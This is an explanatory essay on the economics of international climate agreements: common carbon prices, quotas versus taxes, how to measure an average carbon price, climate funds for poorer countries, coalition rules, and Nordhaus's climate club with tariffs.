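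Weitzman rejects consensus more firmly. He observes that the UN climate talks already work by consensus, which most people interpret as near-unanimity, and that serious progress under such a rule seems "virtually impossible". His majority vote prevents one country from holding back the rest. But the lowest-pledge rule attracts cautious governments because no country has to pay a higher price than it proposed. Majority voting removes that protection, so a country that expects to lose the vote has a good reason to stay away.

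### Breaking the agreement or staying out

A common price also needs enforcement. With ten equal countries at $50, and again a million tons of total cuts for each dollar on the price, each country gains $125 million. If one country went back to $5 while the others stayed at $50, its gain would rise to about $226 million. Cramton and colleagues assume that the other nine would prevent this, perhaps with trade sanctions, though they think the wish to save face might be enough.

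In the model, countries are free not to sign, and staying out is tempting. If one of the ten stays out, each of the other nine gets only nine tons of cuts for each ton of its own, so their preferred common price falls to $45. The outsider charges $5 and gains about $204 million, compared with $125 million as a member.

The nine members could threaten to abandon the agreement unless the outsider joined. If the outsider believed them, it would join, because it would gain only about $24 million without any agreement. But carrying out the threat would hurt the nine, since each would gain about $104 million by continuing without the outsider and only about $24 million by giving up.

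The lowest-pledge rule therefore gives a country a reason to offer more once it is inside the agreement, but not a reason to join. Cramton and colleagues accept this, concluding that without outside penalties only about two countries would realistically hold together, and that three equal countries would be close to breaking up. Jakob, Lessmann and Wildgrube (2014) describe similar results from early models of climate agreements, including one that Michael Hoel published in 1992. In these models, an agreement could generally keep only a few members or achieve only small gains.

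A less demanding agreement may do better. Finus (2004) found that modest targets can attract enough additional members to lower emissions and raise welfare, though not to the best possible level. In the example of ten equal countries, a group that always charges the price that suits its members best can keep at most three members, at $15 a ton. A group that charges half its preferred price can keep six, and because six members would prefer $30, they also charge $15. Assuming that outsiders charge $5, the world gets 29% of the gain that all ten could achieve together in the first case and 38% in the second. A low common price may thus be worth accepting if it brings in more countries.

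### Common prices and common cuts

Economists were studying this kind of bargaining well before the *Nature* comment. *Incentives to Diffuse Advanced Abatement Technology Under the Formation of International Environmental Agreements* uses a version in which each country proposes either a uniform tax rate or a uniform emission reduction, and the smallest proposal binds everyone. The country that makes the smallest proposal is called the "bottleneck country".

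Some of this work casts doubt on whether the shared number should be a price. Endres and Finus (2002), in *Quotas may beat taxes in a global emission game*, studied two countries negotiating over either a uniform emission tax or a uniform reduction quota. They wanted to explain why governments mostly use direct limits on pollution even though economists recommend taxes or permit markets. As the title suggests, the quota can do better than the tax.

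An example with two countries shows how this can happen. They start with equal emissions, and each dollar on a common carbon price again cuts the total by a million tons. Country A makes 60% of the cuts and suffers $20 of damage per ton, while Country B makes 40% and suffers $30. Their preferred common prices are about $33 and $75, so the lowest-pledge rule sets the price at $33 and achieves 89% of the possible gain. But Country A makes most of the cuts and suffers less from emissions, so it ends up slightly worse off than if the two had acted separately and would probably refuse to sign.

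Now suppose they negotiate over an equal percentage cut, so each cuts the same number of tons. Each country would like both to cut 24 million tons. At that level, A's last ton costs it $40 and B's last ton costs it $60. For each country, that cost equals what it saves when both cut a ton. This wastes some money, because B makes cuts that A could have made for less. But together they cut 48 million tons instead of 33 million and get 96% of the possible gain, and both do better than they would separately.

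The result reverses if A suffers the $30 of damage and B the $20. Both countries then prefer a common price of $50, which gives them the full possible gain, while the lowest proposal for an equal cut gives about 85% of it. A common price works well when the countries with cheap cuts also suffer the most damage, and badly when they suffer the least.

Other models favour taxes for a different reason. Azacis (2025), in *Emissions Taxes Versus Tradeable Permits With Many Countries*, cites a finding that a global agreement may be self-enforcing with emission taxes but not with tradable permits. Economists therefore cannot tell from bargaining theory alone whether a price or a quantity makes the better common commitment. Under either, a country can offer more because the others must do the same. For a quantity, countries would first have to agree on what counts as an equal limit.

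## Why a carbon price was chosen as the shared number, and how it would be measured

Bargaining theory doesn't settle whether countries should share a price or a quantity, so the choice depends on practical matters. Countries must be able to negotiate the commitment as a single number, and it should require similar effort from each of them. They must also be able to check each other's compliance, and each government needs room to meet the commitment in its own way.

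Weitzman gives a slightly different list in his chapter of the book by Cramton and colleagues. He wants a commitment that keeps the cost of cutting emissions low and gives each country a reason to want the others to do more. He also wants a single figure that stands out as the natural one to agree on, which the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point. He believes countries could negotiate one price more easily than a separate quantity for each of them, but admits this is "more of a plausible conjecture than a rigorous theorem".

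### The trouble with limits on emissions

An equal percentage cut from 1990 emissions does well on most of these points. It is a single number, countries can estimate their emissions from the fuel they burn, and each can make the cuts however it likes. But it doesn't require a similar effort from every country, and the Kyoto negotiators could not fix this. *How to Negotiate Ambitious Global Emissions Abatement* (Cramton, Ockenfels and Stoft, 2013) lists ten characteristics that negotiators tried to build into a fairer formula, including population growth, income per person, the share of renewable energy and the amount of fossil fuel used to make exports. Each one helps some countries and hurts others, so negotiators who argue about the formula soon end up arguing about the targets.

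Targets based on past emissions also give countries a reason to delay. If governments expect to negotiate cuts from their 2020 emissions, for example, a country that cuts before 2020 makes its own target harder to meet. Under a common price it would gain nothing by waiting, because higher emissions would mean more tons to charge for.

Poorer countries have a further objection to emissions caps. Cramton and colleagues report that the United States tried to persuade India to accept a cap near its current emissions, which would have kept India's emissions per person below the American level in 1880. A carbon price sets no such limit, so India could charge the same price as the United States and eventually emit as much per person.

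Equal permits for every person would remove that complaint, and Cramton and colleagues consider it the only focal point for fairness. The difficulty, as at Kyoto, is the amount of money that would change hands. Gollier and Tirole, who prefer an international permit market, cite World Bank figures for 2011 that put emissions per person at 17 tons in the United States, 1.7 in India and 5 worldwide. At those emissions, if everyone received permits for 5 tons and permits cost $30 a ton, Americans would have to buy permits for about 12 tons per person. That would cost each person $360 a year, or more than $1,400 for a family of four. India could sell permits worth about $100 per person without cutting its emissions. Gollier and Tirole call equal per-person emissions "a complete nonstarter for the developed world".

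### Dividing a fixed total

Gollier and Tirole would have countries first agree on a world total of emissions permits and then divide it. Suppose ten countries have agreed to share 100 million permits. If one of them accepts 8 million instead of 10 million, the others can share the extra 2 million and world emissions stay the same, so its restraint gives them no reason to hold back in return. Cramton and colleagues describe the incentive as "I will actually do less if you do more". By contrast, a country that accepts a higher common carbon price gets a higher price in all the other countries too.

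Countries can easily support a strict limit on total emissions before anyone knows who must meet it. Each then has an incentive to claim a generous share, and the claims will probably add up to more than the limit. If countries start with national shares instead, they can reach agreement by letting the total grow, which is roughly what happened at Kyoto.

A limit on emissions works well if countries can agree on their shares, but that agreement is the difficult part. Gollier and Tirole imagine 100 identical countries in which each ton emitted anywhere does $1 of damage to every country. Each could avoid 80% of its emissions for $50 a ton and the rest for $200 a ton. Acting alone, none would spend $50 to save itself $1. But if they voted on an equal limit per person, all would choose the 80% cut, because each country would then save $100 for every $50 it spent. They would make the same cut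 if they voted on a price. The argument for a price therefore depends on countries being different and finding an equal price fairer than any equal limit.

### Surprises in the economy

A country that accepts an emissions limit also gambles on its own growth. Cramton and colleagues give the example of a country that expects to emit 100 million tons without any climate policy. It can accept either a limit of 90 million tons or a carbon price of $20. If its forecast is right, the two have the same effect, because the price cuts emissions by 10% and costs the country $100 million.

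Suppose the economy grows faster and emissions without a policy would be 110 million tons. The $20 price still cuts them by 10%, to 99 million, and the cost rises to $110 million. Under the limit, the country must also buy permits for the extra 9 million tons, for another $180 million. The faster growth adds $10 million to the country's costs under the price and $190 million under the limit. If emissions turned out 10% lower than expected, the country would gain $190 million under the limit, but a government might well not want to bet on that.

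Cramton and colleagues also use a real forecast, though they probably misread it. They say that in 1999 the US energy department expected China to emit a total of 7.5 billion tons of carbon dioxide from 2008 to 2012, and that China emitted 36.6 billion. If China's limit had been set at the forecast, it would have been 29 billion permits short, which would have cost it $874 billion at $30 each. But China was already emitting more than 3 billion tons a year in the late 1990s, so the department would have been predicting that its emissions would fall by half. The forecast was probably in tons of carbon, each of which makes about 3.7 tons of carbon dioxide. In that case the shortfall was closer to 9 billion tons, or some $270 billion, which is still a large bill for a country that had expected the limit to cost it nothing.

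A common price protects governments from such bills by letting emissions vary. In the example above, the fast-growing country emits 99 million tons under the price, and nobody has to make up the difference. A limit would make that country pay another to cut more. People who care most about staying within a fixed carbon budget may therefore prefer the limit, although countries would have to revise it too as they learned more about the climate.

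A carbon price also preserves the effect of voluntary cuts. If a city cuts its emissions by more than its government requires under a fixed total, it frees permits that somebody else can use. Under a carbon price, the city's extra cuts don't make it cheaper for others to emit, so total emissions fall by the full amount.

### How the average price works

Under the proposal by Cramton and colleagues, a country complies if

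total carbon revenue ÷ total carbon emissions ≥ P,

where P is the agreed minimum price. The revenue can come from a carbon tax, from fuel taxes or from the sale of permits. If a government gives permits away, it still counts them at their market price, because a company that uses a free permit gives up the chance to sell it.

A country might emit 100 million tons a year. It taxes 40 million tons at $30 a ton, which raises $1.2 billion. Another 50 million tons require permits, which trade at $20 a ton. The government auctions half the permits and gives the rest to industry, but all of them count, so they add $1 billion. The remaining 10 million tons carry no charge. The average price is $2.2 billion divided by 100 million tons, or $22 a ton. If the permits given away didn't count, the average would be $17.

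Suppose the agreed minimum is $25. The country is then $3 short on each of its 100 million tons, or $300 million in total. If emissions stayed the same, it could make up the shortfall by raising the tax from $30 to $37.50. It could also buy pricing credits representing $300 million of carbon revenue from a country that had collected more than required. These would probably cost well under $300 million, because the seller keeps its revenue and has to recover only the cost of its extra emissions cuts. Countries could also average their prices over more than one year.

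That would help countries with permit markets, because their average price can change even when their policy doesn't. If the permit price in the example fell from $20 to $10, the country's average would fall from $22 to $17. Parry therefore wants these countries to withdraw some permits when the price falls too low.

The government can give all the revenue back without weakening the policy, provided the refund does not depend on how much people emit. Cramton and colleagues give the example of a gasoline tax that collects $500 from the average person. If everyone gets $500 back, someone who buys less gasoline still keeps every dollar they save in tax.

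Governments could charge different prices for different fuels and customers, but this can waste money, just as different prices in different countries do. A country that charges $50 on half its emissions and nothing on the rest has the same average price as one that charges $25 on everything. If both halves respond equally to a price, the two countries cut the same number of tons, but the cuts cost the first country twice as much. Cramton and colleagues would limit how uneven the prices could be and would have exporters pay close to the global price.

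Countries would agree on a path for the minimum price and revise it every five years or so, but companies that build power stations need to know the price much further ahead. Gollier and Tirole point out that once companies have invested, governments will be tempted to let the price fall. Governments face the same temptation in a permit market, where they can lower the price by issuing more permits.

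### Which policies count

A carbon price leaves governments less freedom than an emissions limit, because ordinary regulations do not count towards it. A country may set strict building standards or close its coal plants, but it still has to charge for carbon emissions. Cramton and colleagues might make an exception for renewable energy subsidies at first. They would estimate what carbon price would have achieved the same cut in emissions and credit the country with that price, whatever the subsidy cost.

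Gollier and Tirole think countries should have more freedom in how they cut emissions. A poor country might want cheap cement so that its people can afford houses, for instance, and other countries have no reason to object if it cuts emissions elsewhere, because they care about how much carbon dioxide it emits in total.

Cramton and colleagues reply that this freedom leads to expensive policies. Kyoto's permits belonged to governments, so companies could emit without them. Suppose a government had permits for 1.2 billion tons and its country emitted 1 billion. At $30 each, it could sell the spare permits for $6 billion without charging anyone at home for carbon. A $30 domestic carbon tax might cut emissions to 900 million tons and free another $3 billion of permits to sell, but the government would have to collect $27 billion in new tax, which few politicians would welcome. Many governments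 subsidized clean energy instead, as the limit allowed. Gollier and Tirole themselves found that some of these subsidies cost as much as €1,000 per ton of carbon dioxide avoided.

### Can a government fake its carbon price?

Gollier and Tirole doubt that other countries could tell whether a government was really charging the agreed price. Because most of the climate benefit goes to other countries, the government may not try hard to collect the carbon tax. They cite Greece's trouble collecting ordinary taxes as a warning. A government could also collect the tax in full and quietly give the money back.

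Suppose a factory emits a million tons and pays $30 million in carbon tax. If the government gives it a fixed $30 million tax cut, the factory still saves $30 for every ton it avoids. If the government instead refunds $30 for each ton emitted, reducing emissions saves the factory nothing. The country reports the same carbon revenue in both cases. To tell them apart, inspectors would have to examine the country's subsidies and other taxes, where the government could easily disguise the refund.

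This trick would not work under a limit on the country's emissions, because a factory with its carbon tax refunded would emit more and the country would need more permits. Gollier and Tirole also think a nation's emissions are fairly easy to calculate. Inspectors add up the fuel the country extracts and imports, then subtract its exports and any increase in stocks. Satellites can already observe how much carbon forests and farmland absorb.

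Cramton and colleagues answer that emissions figures can be faked too. India has more than 500 coal mines and China more than 18,000, and a government could misreport what they produce. It would also have more reason to do so under a permit market, because a corrupt ruler could let a company hide some of its emissions and then sell an honest country the permits the company should have used. Under a price commitment, a company that bribes the tax collector reduces its country's carbon revenue, so the government has to charge other companies more to reach the minimum.

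Under the proposal, an organization such as the International Monetary Fund or the World Bank would audit the carbon-price revenue, since both already do similar work. A country that refused to open its books would count as having broken the agreement. Inspectors could also check many prices directly every year, at petrol stations and on electricity bills. Governments have often set emissions targets, by contrast, 10 to 15 years ahead, by which time someone else may be in office.

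These answers deal better with false accounts than with secret refunds. A petrol subsidy is visible at the pump, but a steel company's tax cut is not, and honest accounts may describe it as something other than a refund. The average price is also revenue divided by emissions, so inspectors would need to measure both. Gollier and Tirole have the stronger case on this point. A price commitment would work best among governments with reasonably open budgets, or where inspectors have wide powers to examine those budgets.

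### How many numbers countries would have to negotiate

Gollier and Tirole also question whether a price is simpler to negotiate than a permit market. A price is one number only until poorer countries ask for help with the cost. Then n countries must agree on the price and on n payments into or out of a climate fund, which makes n + 1 numbers. A permit market also needs n + 1 numbers, a total and n national shares.

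Cramton, Ockenfels and Stoft, in *Symposium on International Climate Negotiations*, respond that a formula could replace the n payments with a single number that sets how generous the fund is. They add that Gollier and Tirole do not answer the claim that countries have found permit shares impossible to negotiate.

In their chapter of the 2017 book, however, Gollier and Tirole propose a formula that simplifies the permit shares in the same way:

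country's share of permits = g × its share of world emissions + (1 − g) × its share of world population.

Countries would only have to choose the total and g, a number between 0 and 1. Permits would follow current emissions at g = 1, which suits the United States, and would be the same for everyone at g = 0, which suits India. If g were one half and the total equalled 2011 emissions, Americans would get permits for 11 tons each and Indians for 3.3. Americans would have to buy about $180 worth of permits per person, half as much as under equal shares.

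So both designs can be reduced to two numbers, which means simplicity alone does not favour the price. A better argument for a price is that it would leave countries less money to fight over. Cramton and colleagues estimate that if a $20 carbon price led India to cut its 2 billion tons of emissions by 10%, it would cost the country about $2 billion a year. Permits for the same 2 billion tons would be worth $40 billion. Negotiations over permits might still end in a modest transfer, but each percentage point of India's allotment would be worth $400 million.

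### Fuel taxes and subsidies

Most countries taxed fuel long before carbon taxes were proposed, and many also subsidize it. Whether a country meets the minimum can depend on how these policies are counted. International organizations already calculate carbon prices in different ways. The World Bank classes carbon taxes and permit markets as direct carbon pricing and fuel taxes as indirect. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adds all three together into an "effective carbon rate". It also calculates a net rate, which subtracts subsidies that make fossil fuels cheaper.

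Suppose the country with the $22 average also collects $1.5 billion from old fuel taxes and spends $1.3 billion a year on keeping fuel cheap. Its score against a $25 minimum then depends on which of these amounts are counted.

| What counts | Net revenue | Average price | Meets $25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon tax and permits | $2.2 billion | $22 | No |
| Carbon tax, permits and fuel taxes | $3.7 billion | $37 | Yes |
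| All of these, minus fuel subsidies | $2.4 billion | $24 | No |

Cramton and colleagues would count all charges on carbon, whatever their original purpose. This is simple, and a government could not raise its measured carbon price by relabelling a road tax as a climate tax. But Gollier and Tirole object that countries have other good reasons to tax fuel, such as traffic and local air pollution, which vary from place to place. When they wrote, a litre of petrol cost 2 cents in Venezuela, 97 cents in the United States and 209 cents in Belgium. A single minimum would give a country credit for taxes unrelated to the climate and might let it do nothing new.

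Parry prefers a measure that reflects how much each charge reduces emissions. He converts a fuel tax into a price per ton of carbon dioxide and weights it by the share of cuts that would come from that fuel if the whole economy paid the same carbon price. For example, a litre of petrol produces about 2.3 kilograms of carbon dioxide, so a tax of 60 cents a litre comes to about $260 a ton. Suppose petrol accounts for 30% of a country's emissions but would provide only 10% of the cuts, because drivers change their habits less readily than power stations switch fuels. If the country has no other charges, its average price is $78 a ton when weighted by emissions and $26 by Parry's method.

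Parry's method better reflects what a country is doing for the climate. But it would require experts to agree on how strongly people respond to fuel prices, and governments could argue about those estimates instead of about targets. Dividing revenue by emissions is cruder but would be easier for countries to check.

In Parry's calculations for 2010, which covered only fuel taxes and subsidies, France had an effective price of more than $40 a ton, while most of the other countries he selected were below $10. A common minimum of $30 would therefore have required large increases from most of the others but none from France. Parry suggests that countries should instead all raise their effective prices by the same amount, perhaps by $20 a ton at first and $70 later.

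Cramton and colleagues consider a similar option, in which countries subtract the fuel taxes they had in a base year. The country in the table would then score $22 again if its fuel taxes and subsidies had not changed. If the measure included subsidies and the country abolished them, its score would rise to $35 without any new tax. That would reward a useful reform, but a country that had never subsidized fuel could not earn the same credit. A future base year would also tempt governments to cut their fuel taxes beforehand and restore them later for credit, so Parry would use a past year.

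## Bringing countries in: payments to poorer countries, coalition rules and penalties

Under a common carbon price, a poor country has to charge as much per ton as a rich one, which can cost it a larger share of its income. Suppose a rich country earns $50,000 per person and emits 16 tons per person, and a poor one earns $2,000 and emits 2 tons. If a $30 price cuts emissions by 10% in both, the cuts cost $24 per person in the rich country, or about 0.05% of income, and $3 per person in the poor one, or about 0.15%.

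Poor countries can also point out that rich countries caused most of the rise in atmospheric carbon over the past 250 years, as Joseph Stiglitz notes in his chapter of the book by Cramton and colleagues. Climate change will probably do the most harm to poor countries, many of which are in the tropics. The 1992 climate convention acknowledged such differences by giving countries "common but differentiated responsibilities", and governments have argued ever since about what that phrase means.

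### One price or several

The simplest way to treat countries differently would be to let poorer ones charge a lower carbon price. Richard Cooper would give some developing countries a few extra years to reach the common price. Staff at the International Monetary Fund later proposed a minimum price that rises with a country's income.

Cramton and colleagues would keep one carbon price for all countries and help poorer ones through a climate fund, which makes payments between countries. Their first reason is that charging different prices wastes money. Suppose that in each of two countries, each dollar added to the carbon price cuts emissions by a million tons. If the rich country charges $30 and the poor one $10, together they cut 40 million tons, at a cost of $450 million to the rich country and $50 million to the poor one. If both charge $20, they cut the same 40 million tons for $200 million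 each.

The total cost falls by $100 million, but the poor country pays $150 million more. The rich country saves $250 million, so it could cover the poor country's extra cost and still come out $100 million ahead. If it keeps the money, the poor country would have been much better off with its $10 price. The case for one price therefore depends on whether rich countries compensate poor ones, and a poor country that doubts they will has good reason to ask for a lower price.

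Equal prices would also prevent some complaints from industry. Cooper points out that if every steelmaker pays the same charge, none can say that its foreign rivals have an advantage. Stiglitz likewise expects that a lower price in developing countries would bring accusations of unfair competition.

The second reason is that a common price removes free-riding among the countries that adopt it, and Cramton and colleagues do not want to lose this benefit by giving each country its own price. This is a good objection to prices that countries negotiate one by one, but a weaker one to a fixed ratio. If poor countries always charged half of what rich ones did, a single negotiated number would still move everyone's price. However, countries would first have to agree on who gets the discount, and they could fail to, as they did with the Kyoto formulas.

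### A formula for the fund

A climate fund could run into the same trouble, so Cramton and colleagues would calculate each country's payment with a formula:

payment into the fund = generosity × excess emissions × carbon price.

A country's excess emissions are the tons it emits beyond what it would emit at the world average per person. Countries below the average have negative excess emissions, so they receive money. The only number left to negotiate is the generosity, which is the same for every country.

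At 2011 emissions, setting generosity at about 2.6% would cover the roughly $2 billion a year that a $20 carbon price might cost India. Each American would pay about $6 a year into the fund, and India would receive about $1.70 per person.

The formula also rewards countries for cutting emissions, since a country that emits less pays less or receives more. But at a generosity of 2.6%, this reward adds only about 50 cents a ton to the $20 price. More usefully, the fund would pay only countries that charge the agreed price, which would give recipients a reason to comply. Donors would have no such reason, because they could stop paying by leaving the agreement.

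Emissions per person are only a rough guide to wealth. A rich country that runs on nuclear power might emit the world average and pay nothing, while a poorer country that burns coal would have to contribute. Cramton and colleagues accept that a realistic formula would need corrections for such cases. Contributions and payouts under the formula also balance only if every country takes part. If a large contributor stays out, the other donors must pay more or the recipients must accept less.

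Stiglitz would have rich countries put 20% of their carbon revenue into a fund. With a carbon price of $20 a ton and 2011 emissions, that would be $68 per American, about eleven times as much as in the example above. But his fund would also help poor countries adapt to a warmer climate, protect their forests and perhaps leave fossil fuels in the ground. He would also have rich countries share clean technology with poor countries, free or at reduced charges, so that they didn't have to buy expensive licences to meet their obligations.

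Cramton and colleagues' high estimate covers only the cost of cutting emissions. Poor countries that need help emit about 12 billion tons a year, excluding China, which has said it does not need the money. If a €30 price cut those emissions by 20%, at an average cost of €15 a ton, the cuts would cost €36 billion a year, or about 0.1% of rich countries' economic output. Cramton and colleagues think €5 billion or €10 billion might be enough at the start, but call all these figures speculative.

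### Why the payments rise with the price

Poor countries tend to favour a low carbon price. *Views of Steven Stoft on Carbon Pricing*, a collection of excerpts from papers by Stoft and Cramton, argues that the fund must therefore depend on the price. The earlier example of ten unequal countries, in which each dollar added to the common price cuts emissions by a million tons, shows why. Eight middle countries each suffer $5 of damage per ton and prefer a price of $50. A vulnerable country suffers $8 and prefers $80, while a reluctant one suffers $2 and prefers $20. Under the lowest-pledge rule, the common price is $20.

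If the others gave the reluctant country a flat $60 million, it would take the money and still prefer a common price of $20. If they instead paid it $3 million for every dollar of the common price, each extra dollar would bring it $3 million in payments and $2 million in avoided damage. A middle country gains the same $5 million per dollar from avoided damage alone, so the reluctant country would also prefer $50.

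If the eight middle countries share this cost, each contributes $375,000 for every dollar of the price, which lowers their preferred price from $50 to $46.25. That becomes the lowest pledge. All ten countries do better than at $20, and the world gets 99% of the largest possible gain.

The table compares this outcome with two others. In one, the vulnerable country pays for the whole fund. In the other, there is no fund, and the reluctant country charges half what the others charge.

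| Gain in millions of dollars | No fund ($20) | Middle countries pay ($46.25) | Vulnerable country pays ($50) | Half price for the reluctant country ($47.50 for the rest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each middle country | 80 | 107 | 125 | 113 |
| The reluctant country | 20 | 124 | 125 | 62 |
| The vulnerable country | 140 | 263 | 125 | 248 |
| World | 800 | 1,243 | 1,250 | 1,213 |

Under the half-price arrangement, the world gets 97% of the possible gain, no money crosses a border, and the eight middle countries are slightly better off than when they pay into a fund. Only the reluctant country does much worse than with the fund, though it still gains three times as much as at $20. The waste is small partly because the reluctant country would make only a tenth of the world's cuts even if it charged the full price. If poor countries had more of the world's cheap cuts, letting them charge half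 would waste more. Still, the example supports different prices more strongly than Cramton and colleagues allow.

### Who decides how generous the fund is

Cramton and colleagues would settle the fund's generosity before the price, because a country cannot say what price it would accept until it knows what it would pay or receive. They compare this to a town deciding how to share the cost of its schools before voting on how much to spend. Voters who dislike the arrangement can vote for a small budget.

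Countries could protect themselves in the same way, by proposing a low carbon price. Rich countries would do so to limit their payments if the fund were too generous, and poor countries would do so to limit their costs if it were too small. The highest price would come from a level of generosity in between.

In the example with ten countries, a payment of $1 million for each dollar of the common price raises that price from $20 to $30, and a payment of $2 million raises it to $40. The price peaks at about $46.67, at a payment of $2.67 million. Above that, the eight donors, rather than the reluctant country, hold the price down, and at $6 million they would propose only $42.50. A fund that is too large therefore does less harm here than one that is too small, but only because eight countries share the cost.

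Donors and recipients would both be tempted to argue for the level of generosity that suited them. Cramton and colleagues would leave the decision to countries between the two, those with emissions per person close to the world average. These countries would pay or receive very little, so they could concentrate on getting a high carbon price. The level would be the median of their proposals, so no single country could shift it much with an extreme proposal.

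This would remove one conflict of interest but leave others. A country with average emissions might still export oil or coal and want a low price, so it could propose a generosity level that it expected to fail. Donors might also refuse to let countries that contribute nothing decide how much donors should pay, even though donors could still respond with a low price.

### Why the fund is hard to agree on

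In the ten-country example, several ways of paying for the fund would leave every country better off than at a price of $20. If the vulnerable country pays half and the middle countries pay the rest, the price is about $48. The vulnerable country then gains $197 million and each middle country gains $116 million, so all of them would benefit. If the vulnerable country pays for the whole fund, the price reaches $50, but that country gains only $125 million. It would rather have no fund, because it would then gain $140 million.

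But the vulnerable country would gain $263 million if the others paid for everything, and each middle country would gain more if the vulnerable country paid. Unlike a common carbon price, the fund gives donors no reason to want higher payments, because at any given carbon price, each extra dollar for the recipients costs the donors a dollar.

The formula may also pay some countries more than they need. At a price of $46.25, the reluctant country receives almost $139 million. If its only alternative were a worldwide price of $20, a single payment of about $34 million would leave it no worse off. Donors could offer that payment on condition that it accepted the higher price, but they would have to bargain with it directly. Stiglitz warns that countries asked what they need will exaggerate, so he would allocate the money by a rule.

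Voters in rich countries may object to any payment. Cooper doubts that an American senator who understood permit trading would vote to let billions of dollars go to the governments of China, Cuba or Russia. Permit trading would probably require larger transfers than a climate fund, but his objection applies to both.

Jeffrey Frankel, an economist who advised the Clinton administration during the Kyoto negotiations, suggested a less visible way to pay poorer countries. They could give free emission permits to their companies, which would sell them to companies in rich countries. Cramton and colleagues describe a version for carbon prices. If the United States owed $10 billion and the price were $20 a ton, poor countries could receive 500 million one-ton credits. Their companies would sell these to American companies, which would use them instead of paying the carbon charge.

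They don't expect this to fool anyone for long, because the United Nations would have to keep public accounts. They would rather make the payments easier to defend. Donors could pay only countries that charge the agreed price, require them to spend the money in the donor country, or raise the money by taxing unpopular polluters. Earlier schemes required recipients to spend the money on approved green projects, which Cramton and colleagues say led to corruption. Requiring recipients to spend it in the donor country also has a drawback, since they may be able to buy the same things more cheaply elsewhere.

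### Going ahead without the reluctant

A group of willing countries could also go ahead without the reluctant ones. Cramton and colleagues suggest that each country name the highest common price it would accept. The common price would be the highest one accepted by countries that together produce, say, 70% of emissions. Only countries that had named at least that price would sign the agreement and take part in the fund.

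In the ten-country example, the reluctant country could then no longer keep everyone's price at $20. If it stayed out and charged only $2, the middle countries would want the nine members to charge $45. That would give the world 90% of the possible gain, compared with 64% when all ten charge $20. Leaving out one country may therefore be better than letting it set the price for everyone.

The reluctant country would gain about $81 million by staying outside, four times as much as when everyone charges $20. The earlier payment of $34 million would no longer persuade it to join, because it could benefit from most of the others' cuts without joining. It would now want about $96 million to accept a price of $46.25. In this case the formula pays more than that, which is enough to bring it in. The middle countries should be willing to pay, since each gains $107 million with the fund but only $102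 million if they leave the reluctant country out.

Staying out also appeals to countries that want a high price. If one of the eight middle countries left as well, the remaining members would lower their price to $40, but the country that left would gain about $162 million. A supermajority rule stops one country from vetoing a high price, but it does not stop others from naming a low price so that they can stay out.

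The 70% rule limits how many countries can stay out by naming a price of zero. Suppose the ten countries have equal emissions and three of them have named zero. If a fourth does the same, countries with only 60% of emissions will accept a higher price, so the common price falls to zero. Each of the other seven therefore knows that the agreement would fail without it. But all ten would rather be among the three outsiders, and the rule does not determine which three can be.

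A treaty that enters into force only after enough countries join works in a similar way. Suppose a treaty for the ten equal countries described earlier sets a price of $50 and requires all of them to join. Each country gains $125 million if the treaty takes effect and about $24 million if it fails, so each has a strong reason to sign. But any country can also block the treaty by refusing to sign, so it can demand something in return for its signature.

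With a threshold of seven, three countries can stay out without making the treaty collapse. The seven members would then want a price of $35 and gain about $69 million each, while each outsider would gain about $129 million. A member that left would get $24 million if the treaty really did collapse, so it would do better to stay.

But the other six could sign a new treaty. At a price of $30, each would gain $55 million instead of nothing. If the seventh country expects them to do this, it can leave and gain about $99 million. The threshold therefore holds the group together only if countries believe that the remaining members would not sign a new treaty after one left.

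### Small or shallow agreements

Scott Barrett, one of the economists behind the experiment on review, studied treaties that have to enforce themselves. No government can force a country to join or stay, so each country must be better off inside the treaty than outside it. William Nordhaus, in his chapter of the book by Cramton and colleagues, summarizes the finding by Barrett and others that agreements on global public goods almost always either have few members or require little of them. Nordhaus calls this the "small coalition paradox".

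Two countries can sustain an agreement because it ends if either leaves. Nordhaus quotes the philosopher David Hume, who observed in 1739 that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, while a thousand people would each look for an excuse to leave the work to the rest. As more countries join a climate agreement, the members want to cut emissions more, so each moves further from what it would do alone. But if one country leaves a large group, the others reduce their efforts only a little, so the country that left saves most of its costs and loses few of the benefits.

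Differences in size make this worse. In Cramton and colleagues' model, a smaller country gains from joining a larger one only if it is more than half the larger one's size. Suppose one country produces 20% of the world's emissions and another produces 5%, and that each ton does $50 of damage worldwide, spread across countries in proportion to their size. Alone, the two countries would charge $10 and $2.50 a ton. Together, both would charge $12.50. The large country would raise its price by a quarter, but the small one would multiply its price by five, so the small one does better by staying out.

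Barrett also reviewed existing environmental treaties. According to Nordhaus, Barrett found that few treaties on global public goods had led countries to do much more than they would have done anyway, and that the successful ones included penalties for outsiders. This evidence does not depend on the model's assumption that countries are selfish.

Cramton and colleagues think the model is too pessimistic. They cite Ostrom's finding that communities sharing a pasture or a fishery usually impose low fines, often a small fraction of what a person could gain by breaking the rules. If people obey anyway, they must have other reasons, such as trust or wanting to keep a good reputation.

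Governments may respond to similar pressures, but they are a harder case than villagers, who meet every day and can see what their neighbours are doing. Ostrom also chose many of her examples because the arrangements had survived, and Cramton and colleagues acknowledge that she did not write directly about cooperation among governments. Her findings show that heavy penalties are not always necessary, but an agreement among a hundred countries may still need them.

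Cramton and colleagues also argue that a price commitment needs smaller penalties than an emissions limit, because unexpected growth does not make a price commitment as expensive to keep. But a country can save money by leaving even when nothing unexpected has happened.

### Nordhaus's climate club

Nordhaus accepts the small coalition paradox and concludes that countries need a penalty from outside the climate agreement. He proposes a climate club, whose members charge a common minimum carbon price and put a tariff on imports from everyone else. The theory of clubs applies to benefits that members can deny to outsiders, such as the use of a golf course. Since members can't deny outsiders a more stable climate, the climate club denies them tariff-free access to its markets instead.

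Border charges also get around the rule in international law that a treaty binds only the countries that consent to it. Members cannot force other countries to price carbon, but they can decide what to charge for goods at their own borders.

Nordhaus would put the same percentage tariff on everything an outsider sells to the club. The more common proposal is to charge for the carbon emitted in making each product, as the European Union now does for some imports. A uniform tariff is simpler, and it can be a much stronger penalty because most of a country's emissions come from things its own people use, which a charge on exported carbon would not cover.

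Suppose a country outside the club emits a billion tons a year and sells the club $200 billion of goods a year. If a $25 carbon price would cut its emissions by 10%, joining would cost it $1.25 billion a year. A 3% tariff could cost it as much as $6 billion a year if its exporters had to lower their prices by the full amount, so it would probably join. If the carbon price were $100 and emissions fell by 40%, joining would cost $20 billion a year. Quadrupling the carbon price would thus make joining 16 times as expensive, and the country would rather pay the tariff.

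Nordhaus tested the idea with a computer model of the world's economy, trade and climate. He tried four carbon prices and eleven tariff rates, from zero to 10%, and looked for groups that no country or set of countries would want to leave or join. Without a tariff, no region took part at any of the four prices.

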